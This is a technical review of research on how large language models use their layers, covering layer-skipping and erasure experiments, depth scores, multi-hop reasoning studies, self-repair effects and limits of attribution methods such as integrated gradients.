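The agreement between skipping and erasure is weaker support than it looks, because the erasure result nearly implies the skipping result. If erasing the state at "France" after layer 40 leaves the answer unchanged, then little after that point depends on the state, and what layers 41 to 80 add to it can hardly matter for the answer. (The implication isn't strict, because skipping affects many positions together, and information held at several positions could survive the erasure of any one.) The skipping experiments therefore mostly show that the pattern in the maps extends to ten more problems. They also show that late layers have a large effect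 on the current prediction, which the columns for the question's tokens cannot show.

Local subtraction, which tests one pair of layers at a time, gave sparser results. Only some pairs showed a strong dependence between their layers across positions, and the two layers were not always close together. Csordás and colleagues compare these pairs to induction heads, a known mechanism in which attention finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

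Skipping layers gave similar results in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. In the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model, every layer had somewhat more effect on later predictions, but the contrast between the two halves of the model remained. That contrast was weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B.

Qwen 3 32B behaved differently. Its early layers seemed to build very little on one another's results from earlier tokens. The model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64, where a single layer drew on the contributions of many earlier layers. Its last layers still had little influence on later tokens. But it started combining information 63% of the way through its layers, which does not fit a general rule that models finish doing so by the middle layer.

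### Harder problems

Reading individual maps doesn't scale to hundreds of problems, so Csordás and colleagues reduced the skipping results to one number, the depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ is the importance of layer *l*. They measure it by skipping the layer for all tokens up to a cut within the answer, then averaging the changes in later layers' contributions for the tokens after the cut. A second version uses the change in the output probabilities instead. For example, four layers with importances 4, 3, 2 and 1 have a depth score of (4 + 6 + 6 + 4)/10 = 2. The score rises as importance shifts towards the upper layers.

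They computed the score on MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, and on MQuAKE, whose questions require a known number of hops from one fact to the next. They used 20 random examples for each difficulty level and each number of hops. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops in Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 8B or the Qwen 3 models.

With 20 examples per level, the experiment would probably detect a large shift but could miss a small one. The score also stays at 2 if a harder problem doubles the importance of every layer, which changes the importances in the example to 8, 6, 4 and 2. And because the score counts only effects on later tokens, it doesn't change when the late layers do extra work for the current token. Curth and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with one-token answers, and they found limited signs that some pretrained models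 use more layers for longer chains.

### Training for deeper computation

Csordás and colleagues tested the possibility that the models had never needed to compute in many steps. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B for 10,000 training steps on the arithmetic part of DeepMind Math, a collection of automatically generated problems. The fine-tuning seemed to work at first, because later layers became considerably more important for future tokens in the skipping experiments.

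The IG and erasure maps showed that most of the increase came from the last one or two tokens before the answer. The other tokens stopped mattering at about the same depth as before, which suggests that the model still used them in parallel. Training the model to predict only the answers, not the questions, made no difference. This is the paper's best example of what the maps add to layer skipping, because the skipping results alone would have suggested that fine-tuning had made the computation deeper.

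Training from scratch had more effect. The researchers trained models with 244 million parameters on the same kind of arithmetic, using two designs. One was a standard transformer, and the other was MoEUT, an earlier design by Csordás and others that reuses layer weights at different depths, so an operation learned for an early step is also available for a later one. They trained each design once to predict both questions and answers and once to predict only the answers, then drew erasure maps for four examples.

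All four models showed some of the staircase pattern missing from the pretrained models, with later steps reaching into higher layers. The standard transformer trained to predict both questions and answers left its second half largely unused, as the large language models did, while the one trained only on answers used many more layers. MoEUT used more of its depth under both kinds of training, especially when it learned only the answers.

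Csordás and colleagues suggest that predicting a question takes up capacity because its content is largely unpredictable, whereas an answer follows from the question. They also report accuracies on longer multiplication and division problems to test whether the models generalise beyond their training data.

| Design | Trained on questions and answers | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
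| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Within each design, the model that used more depth was also more accurate, but this did not always hold between designs. When trained on questions and answers, MoEUT used more of its layers than the standard transformer but solved fewer problems. All the models failed one of the mapped examples, so a deep column in a map does not guarantee a correct computation. The researchers also read these maps by eye, and they leave automatic comparison of a map with the structure of the problem to future work.

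Adding layers during training can also change how a model uses depth. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models that started with a few layers and grew by repeatedly inserting copies of layers from the middle. They compared two versions of this procedure, MIDAS and LIDAS, with conventional training and LN-Scaling, which scales the normalised values in each layer to make deep layers more useful.

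Kapl and colleagues adopted the depth score, layer skipping and the comparison of contributions with the state, but used neither IG nor residual erasure. What they call "erasing" a layer's contribution is layer skipping in this report's terms. They replaced the logit lens with the tuned lens, which trains a small adapter for each layer before reading out a prediction. On a test of tracking variables' values, the conventional 24-layer model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer.

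The table compares their 1.7-billion-parameter models. The reasoning primitives are simple synthetic tasks such as copying words and looking up a variable's value.

| Training method | Depth score compared with conventional training | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| MIDAS | Higher | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | Higher | 18.6% | 47.3% |
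| LN-Scaling | Lower | 11.0% | 44.4% |

Growing a model raised both its depth score and its accuracy. But LN-Scaling lowered the depth score and still beat both conventional training, by almost ten points, and MIDAS on the reasoning primitives. The depth score is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model reasons. Nobody drew erasure maps for these models, so whether the grown ones rely on the later parts of a problem up to higher layers is unknown.

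### Larger models and models trained to reason

Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and found that deeper models tended to perform better even after controlling for width. This does not show whether the additional layers do something new.

They compared the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the 48-layer 14B model. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller one's, which took 1,344 maps and 80 GPU-days. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway up each model. They infer that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. The pattern suggests that the two models process information in a similar order, but even the best-matching layer may leave much of the larger model's state unpredicted, and the experiment covers only one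 pair of models.

Hu and colleagues compared more sizes, studying 12 models from the Qwen 2.5 family. Each of the four sizes had a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a DeepSeek-R1-Distill version. DeepSeek made the distilled versions by training the base models on long written-out solutions from its reasoning model R1. The four sizes have only three different depths, because the 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers.

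In Hu and colleagues' IG and erasure maps for GSM8K, the answer's dependence on earlier layers falls markedly in the second half of the model, at a similar relative depth in every size. If the fall came at 60% of the depth, for example, it would be around layer 17 in a 28-layer model and layer 38 in a 64-layer one. Larger models would then use more layers and also leave more unused. Hu and colleagues don't give a number for where the fall occurs, so this comparison is again by eye.

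The distilled models did not depend on deeper layers than the base models did. Hu and colleagues conclude that the distilled models probably reason better because they write longer solutions, without using more depth per token. The maps are consistent with this explanation, which makes sense because a model that writes out an intermediate result can feed it back in at the bottom layer.

The paper's best-known numbers are in its table of effective depths, which uses three measures, none of which involves IG or erasure. The first is the cosine similarity between a layer's contribution and the state it adds to, which is negative when the contribution partly cancels the state and positive when it reinforces it. Csordás and colleagues had found that in Llama 3.1 70B this similarity switches from mostly negative to positive around the middle of the model. Hu and colleagues take the layer where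 this switch occurs as the effective depth.

The other two measures use the logit lens. One is the layer where the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction falls below half its maximum. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The other is the layer where the overlap between the two predictions' top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. Dividing the layer number by the total number of layers gives a ratio. The table below shows the range of these ratios across the three models of each size and three datasets, excluding two outliers.

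| Size | Layers | Cosine similarity | Logit lens, KL divergence | Logit lens, top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61–0.75 | 0.75–0.89 | 0.86–0.89 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.61–0.75 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.89–0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.56–0.69 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.94–0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.67–0.73 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.92–0.97 |

The ratios vary more between measures than between sizes. In the 32B models, 17 to 21 layers lie above the effective depth by cosine similarity, but only 2 to 5 by top-five overlap. "How much of its depth does the model use?" therefore has no single answer here, and the answers from the lens also depend on the thresholds. (The effective depth of Gahtan and colleagues is something else again, a similarity score that is not comparable with any of these.)

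Both outliers are on GSM8K: a ratio of 0.07 for the distilled 1.5B model, using KL divergence, and 0.43 for the 7B base model, using cosine similarity. The distilled model scores 0.75 and 0.89 on the other datasets, so it probably did not stop computing after the second layer on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, especially the two based on the lens.

They also used the table to test whether harder tasks require more depth, comparing HellaSwag (plausible continuations of everyday texts), GSM8K and AIME24 (a high-school maths contest). They found the effective depth largely consistent across the three datasets. This is a fair summary, though in the KL divergence column the effective depth rises by one to four layers from HellaSwag to AIME24 in all six 1.5B and 14B models. It stays the same in the 7B models and falls by one or two layers in the 32B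 models. The datasets differ in subject and style as well as difficulty, so even a consistent rise would have been hard to interpret. The IG and erasure maps cover only GSM8K, so they are no help with this comparison.

### From single questions to agents

The models in these depth studies date from 2024 and 2025, and the tests used short, self-contained problems. In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) applied layer skipping and the three effective-depth measures to longer tasks in which a model works over several turns and uses tools. They studied GLM-4.5-Air, MiniMax-M2 and two versions of Qwen3-30B, but used neither IG nor residual erasure.

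In the first turn of a coding task on Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the middle and upper layers had little influence on later tokens, much as in the earlier results. By the fourth turn, layers 10 to 45 had much more influence. The same shift appeared in other sets of tasks and in MiniMax-M2. Part of the shift, at least in the dependence between layers, may come from the measure. Cui and Luo record the largest effect over all positions, and later turns contain more text and so more chances for a large value.

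The effective-depth ratios range from 0.26 to 1.00. For Qwen3-30B, the switch in cosine similarity comes at 0.40 to 0.42 of the depth, while the lens measures give 0.92 to 0.98. In GLM-4.5-Air, the cosine switch comes at 0.28 on research tasks and at 0.74 on coding and on questions about tables. That gap is hard to reconcile with a fixed depth of processing, but the same model's ratios on KL divergence are closer together, at 0.67, 0.70 and 0.78 for the three kinds of task.

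## Does fading dependence show that later layers do not reason?

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* takes the fading columns in its arithmetic maps as a sign that "no composition is happening", meaning that the models do not solve parts of a problem and then build on the results. The argument has five steps:

1. Erasing the state of an earlier token has little effect on the answer past the middle of the network.
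2. So the layers above the middle take nothing from that token that the answer needs.
3. A model that worked in steps would need the inputs to later steps in later layers.
4. The maps show no such delay.
5. So the later layers do not combine partial results. They only refine the prediction for the current token.

The observation about erasure holds up reasonably well, although the Qwen 3 models read from the question up to higher layers than the Llama models do. The conclusion drawn from it is more doubtful.

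### The case for the argument

The missing staircase is informative because erasure maps did show one in the small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic. Transformers can therefore learn to read later inputs in later layers, and the maps can detect this.

The maps are uninformative at the position that predicts the answer, but layer skipping provides evidence there. If layer 60 finished a step that layer 70 built on, skipping layer 60 should change what layer 70 adds. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a late layer changed the output but barely changed what later layers added, even at the same position. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so even a rarely used dependence would show up. They infer that the late layers do important work, but mostly independently of one another.

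This is the best evidence for the conclusion, but it comes from skipping one layer at a time. If ten layers each did a tenth of a calculation, skipping any one might change the others' contributions only slightly. Csordás and colleagues think that deeper models take smaller steps over more layers, and skipping single layers would be least sensitive in that case.

### Reading a token and using it

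In the toy network, the answer stops depending on A after layer 1, but layer 2 still squares the value at B, which adds 6 of the final 9. So the column for A shows when attention last reads from A, not when the calculation ends. The column for B can't show when the calculation ends either, because it stays high through the last layer regardless of what the layers compute.

The same gap affects the claim about later inputs. A model that works in steps must *use* them later, but it can *read* them early and keep them at the last position until it needs them. To see this, add a position C that holds 2, and let B hold two numbers that both start at 0. The network computes A² × C = 18 by squaring in layer 2 and multiplying in layer 3. In one version, layer 1 copies both A and C into B. In the other, layer 1 copies only A, and attention in layer 3 fetches C just before the multiplication. Erasing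 A or C by setting it to zero gives these changes in the output:

| | Early reading: erase A | Early reading: erase C | Late reading: erase A | Late reading: erase C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the embedding | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| After layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions perform the same two steps in the same order, but only the second produces a staircase. A staircase is therefore good evidence that a model works in steps, but a model that produces columns of equal height may or may not work that way.

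### Work at the last position

Llama-3-8B seems to do short sums much like the early-reading network. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, gave it problems of the form A + B + C, with numbers up to 100 and an answer of one token. The full model got 99.4% of them right. They then restricted it in three stages:

- After the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over sums that had the same token in that place but different numbers elsewhere. This kept the token's own number and removed everything it had picked up from the others.
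- For the next two layers, only the last position could read from the other positions.
- For the remaining 15 layers, the last position had to work alone. (Every position could still attend to the marker at the start of the text, without which the model breaks down.)

The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums the full model solved. Its performance collapsed when the first stage lasted one layer longer.

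In this restricted model, erasing the numbers can't have any effect after layer 17 of 32, because nothing reads them after that. Their columns would all end at about the same height, just past the middle. Yet no position held more than one of the numbers until the transfer began, so all the addition had to happen during or after the transfer. With the logit lens, the right answer became common among the top three tokens only around layer 24, in both the restricted and the full model. Under the same restrictions, Llama 3.1 8B, the model Csordás and colleagues first used for their flat arithmetic maps, kept 99.5% of its correct answers.

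The full model may not do the task the way the restricted model does. Some direct evidence suggests it does: in the full Llama-3-8B, cutting the last position off from the others in the first of the two transfer layers greatly reduced performance on every task. But the restricted model failed almost completely when Mamidanna and colleagues put the sums into a story about cookies or a line of Python. Those prompts probably require earlier tokens to exchange information first, and the experiment doesn't show where the model does the arithmetic for them.

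The result also doesn't show that the model adds in steps, since it might combine all three numbers at once. Mamidanna and colleagues see no sign that the model computes A + B at an earlier token and adds C later, and they cite similar observations by Csordás and colleagues. So their experiment is evidence against the idea that late layers only refine an answer, but it is consistent with the model not building on partial results.

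Questions that combine two facts give better evidence of reasoning in steps. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer, the model has to get from the song to John Lennon (the bridge entity) and from him to Yoko Ono. The researchers used Patchscopes, which inserts a state into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe the entity the state represents. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable, for questions the models answered correctly.

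| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, at the end of the song title | Answer, at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |

One would expect this order from a model that works in steps, but all these averages lie in the lower half of the network. They may be too low, because Patchscopes runs the inserted state through further layers, which could finish retrieving the fact. At the last position, MLP outputs first favoured the predicted token much later, at layer 33 of 40 in LLaMA 2 13B and 68 of 80 in LLaMA 3 70B. The study is therefore clearer evidence that composition happens than that it happens in the upper half.

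Biran and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall both facts. They took a state from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer and let the model continue. For 32% to 66% of these questions, depending on the model and position, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. This is an upper limit on what the method could achieve in practice, since nobody knows in advance which pair will work. The researchers suggest that the model sometimes reaches the second fact only in layers that no longer store it. If so, the upper layers are worse at this kind of work, but the model still depends on them for it.

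*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar handover with the logit lens. By layer 5 of its model, the bridge entity had a high probability at the first relation word. Above that layer, the final answer gained probability at the second relation word.

### Combining results in parallel or in advance

A model can work in steps without going from left to right. To add 4 + 9 + 2 + 7, it could compute 4 + 9 and 2 + 7 at the same time, then add the results. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this scheme for parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The first layer combines digits into pairs, the second combines pairs into fours, and so on, so a string of *n* digits needs about log₂ *n* layers. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes the same method for sequences of reorderings. The method works because the grouping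 doesn't affect the result, so $a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$.

With this scheme, doubling a problem's length adds only one layer of combining. The depth score could easily miss such a small shift in an 80-layer model.

Parallel combination doesn't fully explain the flat maps, though. If the model stored 4 + 9 at the position of 9 and 2 + 7 at the position of 7, then 4 and 2 would stop mattering at earlier layers than 9 and 7, and the columns would alternate between short and tall. Storing a running total from left to right would also make the columns uneven. Columns of equal height fit best with a model that gathers all the numbers at the last position and combines them there, whether in one step or several.

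It isn't even clear that factual questions with more hops require more layers. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE, the dataset of multi-hop questions that Csordás and colleagues used for their depth score. For four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity became readable at the subject of the question only at layer 5.6. Liu, Liu and colleagues didn't find this inversion for two-hop questions, which may be why earlier work missed it.

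Liu and colleagues warn that readings from such shallow layers are noisy, but the inversion for four-hop questions remained after they filtered the outputs. They suggest that shallow layers recall many loosely related facts, and that attention in deeper layers picks out the relevant one. If they are right, we should expect a depth score to stay flat as hops are added. The deeper layers would still do more than refine the answer, even though the model wouldn't be working through the hops one at a time.

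### Would the tests have caught a delay?

Questions on which a model fails to compose facts can't be used to find the depth at which it composes them. Liu and colleagues sorted MQuAKE questions by whether the model correctly answered them and the single-hop questions behind them. Llama 3 8B correctly answered both the question and its single-hop questions for 46% of the two-hop questions, 26% of the three-hop ones and 33% of the four-hop ones. Csordás and colleagues describe no filter for correct answers, so the model may have failed to chain the facts together in many of their examples.

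*Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to suspect this. It trained models from scratch and tested whether they could give a birth year that required two hops, without writing out the person in between. Transformers with fewer than 8 billion parameters stayed close to random guessing. The ability began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, and adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt mostly removed it. Well-known facts in ordinary pretraining data are probably easier to combine, but models may often show no delay because they lack the skill.

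Averaging over tokens can hide a model's ability to work through more layers on harder questions. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and a harder question makes the model work ten layers longer on one of them. The average over the answer then rises by only half a layer.

Tokens do differ this much. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to find the layer at which the correct token first became the top prediction. For facts with three-token answers, this was around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B for the first token, layer 20 for the second and layer 12 for the third. In ordinary text, it was around layer 5 for words such as "the" and about layer 20 for nouns and verbs. The wording of a solution could therefore affect an average more than the difficulty of the problem does.

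Curth and colleagues make this criticism of both depth studies. It applies more to the effective-depth measures of Hu and colleagues than to the depth score, which takes the largest effect over tokens and averages only over layers. But if an easy answer already contains one token that depends strongly on late layers, that token sets the maximum, and a harder problem can hardly raise the score.

### Family stories with one-word answers

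To avoid these problems, Curth and colleagues used questions that have single-token answers and whose difficulty they could control. Their family stories chain 2 to 10 relations, contain no irrelevant facts, and end in a phrase like "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". They generated 100 stories for each length and tested models with up to 14 billion parameters.

In most of the smaller models, the logit lens showed the right answer emerging at the same layer regardless of chain length. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on short chains than on long ones. This suggests these models need more layers for harder stories. But longer chains also mean longer texts, so the number of relations may not be the only cause.

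More surprisingly, patching showed that with longer chains, information left the relation words in earlier layers. It also began to arrive at the final position earlier, though not in a second set of stories with a richer mix of relations. Curth and colleagues suggest that early arrival could leave more layers for working on the answer. An erasure map of a harder story might then have shorter columns, and anyone looking for taller ones would conclude that the model wasn't using any extra depth.

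They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, trains small additions to some of the weights, here only those in the attention blocks.

| Model | Answers to longer chains emerge later? | Longer chains use more layers for moving information between tokens? | Copes with 11 to 15 relations? |
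|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | In some larger models | Generally | Not tested |
| LoRA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, and uses more layers overall | Performance degrades |

The fully fine-tuned models provide the clearest evidence that transformers can learn to use more depth for harder problems. They also settled the relations in the story in reverse order, from last to first. Both kinds of fine-tuned model passed information about early relations to later relation words in the story, which suggests that they worked out parts of the chain before reaching the question. Pretrained models would benefit less from doing this because they can't predict the question.

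But full fine-tuning destroyed the models' ability to predict ordinary text. GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 14 to over 1,000 on a standard test, while LoRA left it almost unchanged. Curth and colleagues suspect that general language modelling occupies layers that the model could otherwise use for reasoning. Csordás and colleagues suggest something similar about predicting unpredictable questions.

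In an appendix, Curth and colleagues applied two of the older measures to the family stories, the size of each layer's contribution and its cosine similarity to the state. In most pretrained models, they found the same overall pattern as Csordás and colleagues, in which later layers made smaller contributions and increasingly reinforced the existing state. Differences between short and long chains were small and inconsistent, even in models where the logit lens had shown a difference. So these measures can miss an effect that another method detects on the same task.

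The appendix also shows that averaging can't be the whole explanation. In some middle and later layers, contributions were slightly larger for longer chains, but only when averaged over all tokens of the story. The difference did not appear at the final token, where one would most expect the extra work.

Pretrained models show modest evidence of adaptive depth. It is enough to reject the claim that the depth they use never varies with difficulty, but it doesn't show that they usually solve long chains step by step.

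### When the model has to write the solution

The depth studies mostly measure how an intervention changes the probabilities of a fixed text. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, found that layers can look much more important when the model has to write the text itself. They removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Only removing the earliest layers did much damage when they scored the models by the probabilities of the answer options, but removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops when the models had to generate their answers.

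The models wrote out solutions to the maths problems of GSM8K. Removing certain single layers of Qwen3-8B, such as 6, 23 or 35, substantially lowered its accuracy on these problems, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers, whereas knowledge and retrieval depend mainly on shallow ones.

The experiment shows that a model needs its deep layers to produce a correct solution, but not that it reasons in them. Errors accumulate over a long text. If removing a layer makes one token in a hundred wrong, and any wrong token makes the solution wrong, only about 13% of 200-token solutions will stay correct. A layer that only refines the current prediction could therefore be necessary for generating a correct solution. Layer 35 is also the final layer of Qwen3-8B, so removing it may simply garble the output.

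The pattern isn't universal either. When Song and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek R1, accuracy on GSM8K depended mostly on shallow and middle layers in both. They describe the deeper layers as stabilising the result, which is close to what Csordás and colleagues mean by refinement.

### What counts as refining

"Refining the prediction" can include choosing the answer. In multiple-choice tests, Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the model, and the top prediction kept switching between them in the remaining layers. By the depth studies' measures, the second half of such a model only adjusts the probabilities of a few tokens, but those adjustments determine whether the user gets A or B.

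Gupta and colleagues tested this division with patching. They took the state at the last position from a run on a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", and inserted it into a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when they inserted the state in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it past a transition layer. This result confirms that the set of possible answers is fixed by then. It doesn't show that the later layers do the reasoning behind the choice, since the inserted state may already have contained the information that decided it.

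The conclusion that later layers do not combine results therefore contains two claims. The first is that only polishing happens after the model has finished reading the question. The maps can't establish this, and the experiments on short sums contradict it. The second is that pretrained models rarely build one result on another in their upper layers. The skipping experiments support this for most of the models tested, and neither the two-hop questions nor the family stories clearly refute it.

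Csordás and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for model types other than Llama and Qwen. They also acknowledge that their paper doesn't explain how models solve problems of varying complexity if the depth of the computation stays the same. For short sums, a plausible answer is that the model gathers the numbers around its middle layers and combines them at the last position. Nobody has yet traced the calculation for word problems in comparable detail.

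## Do the scores predict what interventions do?

An attribution is faithful if it agrees with what happens when someone changes the parts it names. Each residual erasure score agrees by construction with the intervention it records, which changes one state using one replacement. Readers of a map usually want to infer more, such as whether the model uses a state at all, or what would happen if several states changed together. IG moves all the states together, so its scores may not agree with interventions on single states.

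Removing a part from a normal run shows whether it is necessary for the output. Restoring it in a run where everything else has its reference value shows whether it is sufficient to recover the output. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, call these noising and denoising, and note that they may give moderately different results. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, explain that the usual measures for input tokens follow the same division. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction needs the top-ranked tokens, and sufficiency tests whether those tokens alone are enough.

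### The same attributions, opposite effects

Take the functions min(1, *u* + *v*) and *uv*, both at *u* = *v* = 1 with (0, 0) as the reference state. Along the straight path, both inputs equal α. The gradient of min(1, *u* + *v*) with respect to *u* is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. IG also splits *uv* evenly, like the product worked out earlier. Each input therefore gets 0.5 in both functions, but interventions on them have opposite effects:

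| Function | IG for each input | Change from erasing one | Change from restoring one | Change from erasing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, *u* + *v*) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *uv* | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These numbers are all calculated correctly. In min(1, *u* + *v*), either input is enough on its own, as when two positions both hold the name of a country. In *uv*, both inputs are needed, as when an answer requires two facts. IG gives the average of the two single effects in both rows, so its scores don't distinguish the two cases.

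A model may therefore still use a state whose erasure has no effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would kill him, stopping one soldier doesn't save him, so testing the soldiers one at a time would make it seem that neither was responsible.

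As in the toy network, the effects of erasing each input alone don't sum to the effect of erasing both. They sum to 0 in the first row and 2 in the second, while erasing both inputs changes the output by 1 each time. Two columns of an erasure map can therefore be blank even when the answer depends entirely on those two tokens. Erasing them together would reveal the dependence, but a prompt of 60 tokens has 1,770 pairs of positions at every layer, and the information could be spread over three or more positions.

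### Models that make up for damage

Ablating one layer can also change what other layers do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another layer to compensate, and that late MLP layers push down the most likely token. They were surprised that both effects occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so encourages a network to have backups.

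Normalisation is another source of such self-repair, a finding that Edin and colleagues credit to Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). Suppose two components write 3 and 4 into separate coordinates of a state, which normalisation then rescales to length 1. The state becomes (0.6, 0.8), and if the output is the sum of the coordinates, it equals 1.4. Removing the 3 leaves (0, 4), which is rescaled to (0, 1), so the output falls by 0.4 instead of 0.6. The second component still writes 4, but the rescaling raises its contribution from 0.8 to 1, which makes it appear to compensate for the removal.

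Edin and colleagues identified a further source inside attention. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. If someone suppresses the first attention score, softmax moves its weight to the second position, which supplies the same value, and the output stays at 1. The gradient misses the dependence too. Let $a_j$ be the attention score of position *j*, $s_j$ its weight after softmax, and $g_j$ the gradient of the output *z* with respect to that weight. Then

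$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

If all positions with substantial weight have the same *g*, the differences vanish and so does the gradient, even if the output depends heavily on those positions together. Edin and colleagues report this pattern in every model they tested. Residual erasure has the same problem when two positions hold the same fact, because attention can shift from the erased position to the intact one.

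Layers also counteract one another in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions of different layers over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If two contributions are equally long, the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one added. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show the pattern. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. When the researchers varied the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction varied with it.

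Skipping a layer may therefore change the output less than the size of its contribution suggests, because the next layer then has nothing to reverse. This also makes the layer-skipping evidence about depth harder to interpret. If skipping layer 10 greatly changes what layer 11 adds, layer 11 may have been building on layer 10 or undoing part of its work. The corrections are most pronounced in the first two thirds of the layers, which include the region where Csordás and colleagues found strong dependence between layers. They are also frequent at numbers and punctuation, which make up much of an arithmetic prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline had 12.4 corrections on average and the word "sustainability" had 7.6. But the reversal occurs mostly in the next layer and at the same position, so it can't directly explain effects on distant layers or later tokens.

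### What complete and linear attributions cannot tell

The two small functions show that equal IG scores can accompany opposite effects. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about small changes to an input from its actual value.

The functions *x*, min(1, 2*x*) and min(4*x*, 2 − *x*) illustrate this with a single input. All three equal 0 at the reference state, *x* = 0, and 1 at the actual input, *x* = 1, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each. But at *x* = 1 the first function is rising, the second is flat and the third is falling. The attribution doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the function's values at the endpoints. By linearity, the same holds for a sum of single-input functions, since each input gets the attribution it would get alone.

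The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. IG qualifies, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.
- The reference lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

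Now suppose a user wants to decide between two possible behaviours within the range, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the rule's lowest probability of recognising the first behaviour, over all models that have it, and let sensitivity be the same for the second. Any such rule then satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin achieves equality, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim. IG does satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what users can infer from the resulting numbers.

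A worst-case guarantee could be too pessimistic about real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images. The features were single pixels or table columns, so these experiments are only weak evidence about attributions to whole states in a language model.

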